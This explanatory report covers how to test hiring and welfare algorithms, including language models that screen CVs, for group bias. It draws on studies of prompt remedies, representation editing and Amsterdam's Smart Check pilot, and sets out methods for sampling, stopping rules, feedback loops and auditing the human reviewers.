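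Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the four value tasks in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. They asked for an unbiased answer in two follow-up prompts and repeated the question in a third. They also tried a two-stage prompt, in which the model first decides whether group differences matter and then answers. The table shows approximately how many questions about recruitment efforts GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly, calculated from the published scores.

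| Prompt | Correct when groups should be treated differently | Correct when groups should be treated the same |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 768 of 1,000 | 440 of 1,000 |
| Follow-up prompts (average) | 248 of 1,000 | 907 of 1,000 |
| Two-stage prompt | 897 of 1,000 | 140 of 1,000 |

Both kinds of prompt mostly changed how often the model distinguished between groups, without making it better at recognising when to do so. In the two-stage version, the model decided that differences mattered in 97% of cases, although they mattered in only half. When the researchers supplied the correct first-stage answer themselves, overall accuracy rose from 52% to 86%. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 82% on a task about cultural appropriation, but hardly changed on one about offensive phrases. For some decisions, then, a panel can help most by deciding in advance which differences matter, instead of leaving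 this to the model.

### What the remedies achieve in realistic settings

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions. In simple tests, they kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points in four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6–9 points in the same direction.

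Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. The bias always favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from Meta's description. Describing a fairer recruiter in the prompt may not help either. In Keita and colleagues' main study, the salary gap in favour of men was 1.2–2.3% when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter and 1.0–2.8% when it described a senior expert trained in fairness.

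Further training can change a model more deeply, but there is less evidence about its effect on hiring. *DART* (2026) describes a method that trains a small model on examples from a stronger one, which raised the small model's accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. Because greater accuracy could come with more harmful explanations, the method adds a stage that finds and repairs them. The accuracy gains were measured on multiple-choice questions and may not carry over to recruiters' email.

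Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads. They averaged these numbers over texts about people of one group and over texts about people of another, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race or sex. If v is the model's list of numbers at some point, u is that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups, the edit replaces v with

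v − (v·u − b)u.

If texts about men average 6 along the direction for sex and texts about women average 2, the edit sets every applicant to 4 and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. In the realistic tests, it reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as Morehouse, where most students are Black. The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

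Of these remedies, this one produced the strongest result, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services usually lack. The researchers tested only Black and white candidates and two sexes, and a test of general knowledge doesn't measure how well a model identifies capable staff. The edit also pushes the model towards treating groups identically, which is right for scoring ability but wrong for deciding whether an applicant may wear a hijab. An employer that uses one model for both tasks should apply the edit only to the scoring.

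### Requirements for the hiring company

Suppose the company replaces its formula with a language model that reads CVs. The panel could keep its limit on false negative rates and add three requirements:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| False negative rates for women and men differ by at most 5 points | Run the complete system on the CVs of people who have taken the work test |
| Changing the name and pronouns changes the interview rate by at most 2 points | Score 2,500 pairs of otherwise identical CVs, using many names from each group |
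| Gendered wording changes it by at most 2 points | Give each CV four versions that combine a man's or woman's name with masculine or feminine wording |
| The system follows the panel's list of relevant group differences | Write cases with agreed answers, half of which require identical treatment |

The company needs the work test as well as the paired CVs, because a model that rejected everyone would show no effect of names or wording. The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two versions get different decisions. If this happens in 6% of pairs, about the figure for GPT-3.5, 2,500 pairs are usually enough to estimate the gap to within 1 percentage point, and 1,000 to within about 1.5.

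"The complete system" means the exact model version, prompt, company description and job adverts, and the rule for deciding from the model's answers who gets an interview. Karvonen and Marks's results show why the company should repeat the tests when any of these changes, even if the only change is that the prompt now asks for a reason before each answer.

The panel's list should be specific enough that two people would apply it the same way. It could require the system to ignore sex, ethnicity and parental leave when judging ability, but to pass any request for a disability adjustment to a person. It should also cover memberships. Stanford Law School's *AI's Fairness Problem* warns of screening tools that can't tell a "Women in STEM" group from a "Men in STEM" group. The panel may decide that membership of either group shouldn't affect the score, but that having led the women's group should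 earn credit if the job involves widening recruitment.

Recruiters who see the model's recommendations should take part in the test too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment with 528 people in which participants followed a biased model's recommendations up to 90% of the time. Reading the model's explanations is unlikely to alert recruiters to its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the apparent race or sex had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's stated reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

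## Testing the system before and after release

The hiring panel's tests all use applications that the company already holds. An algorithm can pass such tests and still fail on the next people who apply, as happened in Amsterdam with Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data, so outsiders can compare the results before and after release. By contrast, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

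### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of its investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

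The model used 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which they saw as a likely proxy. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, with "investigation-worthy" as the label. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

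For its fairness measure, the city chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden, and that groups should bear it equally. Lighthouse Reports published several measures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
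| Wrong flags as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city's measure is easier to use because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flags. But it understates the burden on innocent people in a group with a high base rate. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of non-Dutch applicants counted as investigation-worthy. If the city had cut its measure for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (13.7/40.3), compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants.

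The city dropped some features, including age, after hearing from the 15-member Participation Council, and Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input as valuable. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm was disproportionate.

The council's 3% figure also matters for accuracy. The first version of the model caught about 44% of the investigation-worthy Dutch applicants and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. At those rates, if 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, the model would flag about 13 of the 30 and 251 honest people. The "investigation-worthy" label also covers some honest mistakes, so its base rate is probably higher than 3%. However, caseworkers have to find the same few cases, and they flagged only about 7% of people. The council's figure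 therefore meant the model had to meet a demanding standard, but it was not in itself a reason to prefer caseworkers.

### From the first test to the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For comparison, the city also measured which groups its caseworkers wrongly flagged, which organisations rarely do before releasing an algorithm.

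| Who or what screened the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data by nationality and label, as described in an earlier section. The gap almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the reweighting substantially widened the gap in the reliability of flags. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports considers such trade-offs unavoidable, although a more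 accurate model could have narrowed several gaps at once.

In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias returned in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals, whom caseworkers had also wrongly flagged more often.

The model led to too many investigations because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for screening everyone. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the reversal of the bias, for which Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation.

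Accounts differ on when the project ended. The city's entry in the national register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, dates the pilot from April to July 2023 and gives September 2023 as the end date, while Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in the fall of 2024, but the year is probably a mistake, because the article also puts the end nearly a year after the reporters started work in early 2023. The best-supported date for the decision is late November 2023, when Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot.

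### What the city and its critics concluded

Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, thinks the city may have started with too complicated a system, and that it may be too early to use AI this way. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

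The critics believe more testing would not have helped. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, doubts that it is legitimate to judge people by predicting behaviour that nobody can really predict. He suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated, and says her council had always maintained this. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. City council member Elisabeth IJmker asked what else that money could have paid for, and regretted that politicians had never settled which kinds of profiling they considered justified. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

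Groot Wassink was right to stop, given the pilot's results. The model did not reduce investigations or find errors much more reliably, which were the main reasons for having it. Berkers and Chen are also right that stopping did not help the women whom caseworkers wrongly flag. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. The pilot cannot show that every such algorithm will fail. Even a successful pilot would not have answered de Zwart's objection, which is about whether the city should make these predictions at all.

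### Comparing the system with current practice

An organisation can't tell whether an algorithm would improve on its staff unless it tests both, since either may be more biased than the other. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) reported that, according to an internal analysis, the fraud unit of the Dutch benefits agency UWV had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. A fairly tested algorithm might have been an improvement there. In Amsterdam, caseworkers had the opposite bias by nationality, so the city's first model would have put non-Dutch applicants at a new disadvantage.

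The comparison should continue after release. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer tell whether caseworkers would have done better on the same applications. (According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model.) The city could have let caseworkers screen every application without seeing the score, then investigated every applicant flagged by a caseworker or the model. Investigators should not know which of the two flagged an applicant, because they may look harder at cases from a source they trust.

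This design requires more investigations at first. If caseworkers and the model each flag 112 of 1,600 applications (7%) and agree on 40, the city investigates 184 people instead of 112. But it can then count how many errors only the caseworkers found and how many only the model found, and see which groups each wrongly flagged.

The organisation also needs to keep the exact data and code behind each result. When Amsterdam reran some of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't reproduce its original split of the records into training and test data, and some results differed from those in its bias report.

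### Testing combinations of traits

De Zwart warned the city that making the model fairer to migrants overall would not protect migrant women. Suppose 1,600 applicants divide equally into four groups, and the model wrongly flags these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 60 of 400 (15%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Non-Dutch | 20 of 400 (5%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
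| Total | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 1,600 (10%) |

The model passes separate comparisons by sex and by nationality, yet it wrongly flags non-Dutch women three times as often as non-Dutch men. In Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth recommend checking combinations of traits like these, including narrow ones such as disabled Hispanic women over 55. They point out that an auditor can compare error rates without seeing an algorithm's code.

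To test how a system treats people with a combination of traits, an auditor needs records that link those traits. The Swedish benefits data in Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* did not allow characteristics to be combined, and the agency refused to release its code or list of features. An organisation with no data on protected traits can still look for clusters of people with unusual results. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined an algorithm that checked student grants, using a tool that searches for bias without data on who belongs to which group. Someone must then find out who the people in a suspicious cluster are and whether there is a good reason for the difference.

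The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five yes-or-no traits produce 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would leave an average of 50 people in each. If the organisation runs 32 tests and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it should expect one or two false alarms even from a fair system. The best approach is to choose a few combinations in advance, with advice from the people affected, and treat any disparity found in other combinations as a reason to collect more data.

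### Whether the sample can detect a gap

"22% more likely" could describe a serious bias or an accident of a small sample. Suppose half of the pilot's 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 80 men and about 98 women. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.10 × 0.90/800 + 0.122 × 0.878/800) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

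The gap of 2.2 points is only 1.4 times its standard error. A model that treated both sexes equally would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 16% of the time. If the figures were 20% and 24.4%, the ratio between them would be the same, but the chance would be only about 3%. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to judge a pilot, and the organisation should also publish the counts for each group.

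The calculation is most useful before a pilot starts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 12.2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the city would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as many people as it tested. Detecting the same ratio takes more people when mistakes are rarer. If caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and half of those flags are wrong, the city would need about 11,000 applicants of each sex. A smaller pilot can still reveal large gaps, but finding "no significant difference" among 1,600 people is weak evidence that a system is fair.

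### Deciding in advance when to stop

Amsterdam had two broad tests for the pilot, whether the model was unbiased and whether it was better than caseworkers. When the results came in, some of the team still wanted another year. Numerical limits, agreed before anybody has results to defend, make such a dispute less likely. For Smart Check they might have been:

| What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|
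| Share of applications flagged | It is clearly above the caseworkers' 7% after 500 applications |
| Share of investigations that find an error | It is no higher than the caseworkers' share at the end of the pilot |
| Wrong flags per 100 applicants in each chosen group | One group's figure is at least a quarter higher than another's, and chance would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time |

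The third limit would not have caught the gap of 22%, so a panel that considers such a gap unacceptable has to choose a lower limit and a larger sample. It must also decide how often to check. If the city tested the results ten times as they accumulated, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, a fair system would have about a 19% chance of failing at least once. The panel could use stricter limits for the early checks, or accept more false alarms because a needless pause does less harm than months of wrongful investigations.

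Someone must also have the power to stop the system and a duty to act on bad results. UWV's board had the analysis of its fines in December 2025, ten months before journalists reported it. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) describes an algorithm that the Dutch benefits office still uses despite serious criticism from the national Court of Audit in May 2025. It finds parents who may have to repay childcare benefit so that the office can offer them help, which is close to what de Zwart proposed. But a system meant to help people still needs testing, because the Court found that staff who look for misuse could read the notes from parents' conversations with their advisers.

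Public records need updating too. Amsterdam last changed Smart Check's register entry in September 2025. The entry lists the algorithm as out of use but still includes the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats groups more equally.

### People whom nobody checked

A city that investigates only flagged applications cannot tell how many errors its model misses, just as an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose a model screens 10,000 applications and flags 1,000, and investigators find errors in 400 of those. The city knows that 60% of the flags were wrong, but the false negative rate could be anything from 0%, if the other 9,000 applications contain no errors, to 96% (9,000/9,400), if all of them do.

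Checking a random sample of the 9,000 narrows this range. If the city checks 900 and finds errors in 30, it can estimate that there are about 300 errors in all 9,000, which makes the false negative rate 300/700, or 43%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 34% and 52%.

These checks burden 870 people who had done nothing wrong, out of 900 checked. That is more than the 600 whom the model wrongly flagged. Checking only 300 people would needlessly burden about 290, but the range would widen to between 27% and 58%. The city could make the checks gentler, for example by reviewing documents without home visits, although it would then miss some hidden income. It could also spread the checks over several years. Comparing false negative rates between groups takes a much larger sample, because splitting the 30 errors between men and women would leave only about 15 each.

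Random checks can also show whether the groups really differ. In Smart Check's data, 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy, but these figures are a poor guide to ordinary applicants if caseworkers chose whom to investigate. If random checks found errors in 3% of each group, the city would know that the gap came from how it selected people to investigate.

### Feedback from the system's own decisions

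Without random checks, a system's results can keep confirming the assumption it was built on. Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* quotes a Dutch data protection officer's warning about fraud checks in poor neighbourhoods: "We will find fraud here because we have looked."

Suppose 3% of applications in districts X and Y contain errors, but past records show 60 errors in X and 40 in Y because inspectors spent more time in X. The city has 1,000 checks for next year. If it sends them all to X, it will find about 30 more errors there and none in Y, and X's share of the records will rise from 60% to 69%. If it divides the checks 600 to 400, in line with the records, it will find 18 errors in X and 12 in Y. X's share will then stay at 60%, and repeating this split every year won't correct it.

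The same thing can happen when police patrol where they have recorded the most crime, as in the simulation with Oakland's drug records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) proves in a mathematical model that such a system can keep sending officers to the same area whatever the true crime rates are. Adding crimes that residents report to the data weakens the effect but does not remove it, and residents may report some neighbours more readily than others.

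The simplest remedy is to record how many checks produced each finding. In the example, 18 errors from 600 checks and 12 from 400 are both 3%, so the difference between the districts disappears. This works only if inspectors choose whom to check in the same way in both districts, and if Y receives enough checks to estimate its error rate. The organisation should therefore reserve a fixed share of checks for people chosen at random.

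### When a fair decision does harm later

A system can also change the people it judges. Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how loans affect borrowers' credit scores. In their simulation, repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p),

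which is positive only if p is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will break even at p = 0.8, so it will refuse some people who would probably have benefited.

Suppose the bank lends to 100 people in group B who each have an 85% chance of repaying. Their scores rise by about 41 points on average. To reach demographic parity with group A, the bank then approves another 200 people in B with a 50% chance of repaying, whose scores fall by 37.5 points on average. Across all 300 borrowers, the average score falls by about 11 points. If the bank had instead added people with a 75% chance of repaying, their scores would have risen by about 19 points on average, at a small expected loss to the bank.

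Liu and colleagues found that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can help a group, leave it unchanged or harm it, depending on how people's scores respond to loans. This supports Eidelson's worry that relaxed lending criteria can hurt the new borrowers. The finding also shows that a bank pursuing profit can lend less than would be best for borrowers.

Their model covers one round of lending. In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) simulated many rounds and found that enforcing equal opportunity at every step widened the gap in credit scores between the groups, although the disadvantaged group also received many more loans. Whether the extra loans matter more than the wider gap depends on what borrowers do with the money. A loan that pays for training may be worth a lower score, but neither model includes that benefit.

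A lender can test how its loans affect real people by following borrowers near the approval threshold for several years and comparing their scores, debts and income with those of similar applicants it refused. It should also set a limit for harm, such as the share of new borrowers who default, because the fairness measure may look satisfactory while borrowers' finances get worse.

### Testing the people who review the output

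Smart Check only advised staff. According to the city's register entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city trained staff not to trust the model too much. Whether such safeguards work is an empirical question, and reviewers can accept the model's output too readily or override it unevenly.

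In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found an example of uneven overriding in Kentucky, where from 2011 state law made release without cash bail the recommended default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Among similar defendants whom the risk tool had rated moderate risk, judges overrode the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, but judges override it and set cash bail for 30% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white defendants. An auditor who examines only the tool will find identical recommendations and miss this disparity. The organisation should therefore record each recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any override, then compare override rates among people with the same score.

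Banning overrides would also stop judges who do better than the tool, but it is difficult to tell good overrides from bad ones. If a judge detains someone against the recommendation, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, researchers can compare judges who override often with those who seldom do. If the judges who override often detain many more Black defendants but prevent hardly any additional crime, most of those overrides were probably mistakes.

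Auditors have begun to study whole processes in this way. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) uses five years of real decisions from a public employment system to compare groups at successive stages of recruitment and over time. The hiring company could do the same on a small scale by recording who applies, whom the model recommends, whom recruiters interview and who gets the job. It could also slip applications with known scoring errors into recruiters' normal work, half from women and half from men, and count how many errors recruiters correct for each sex.
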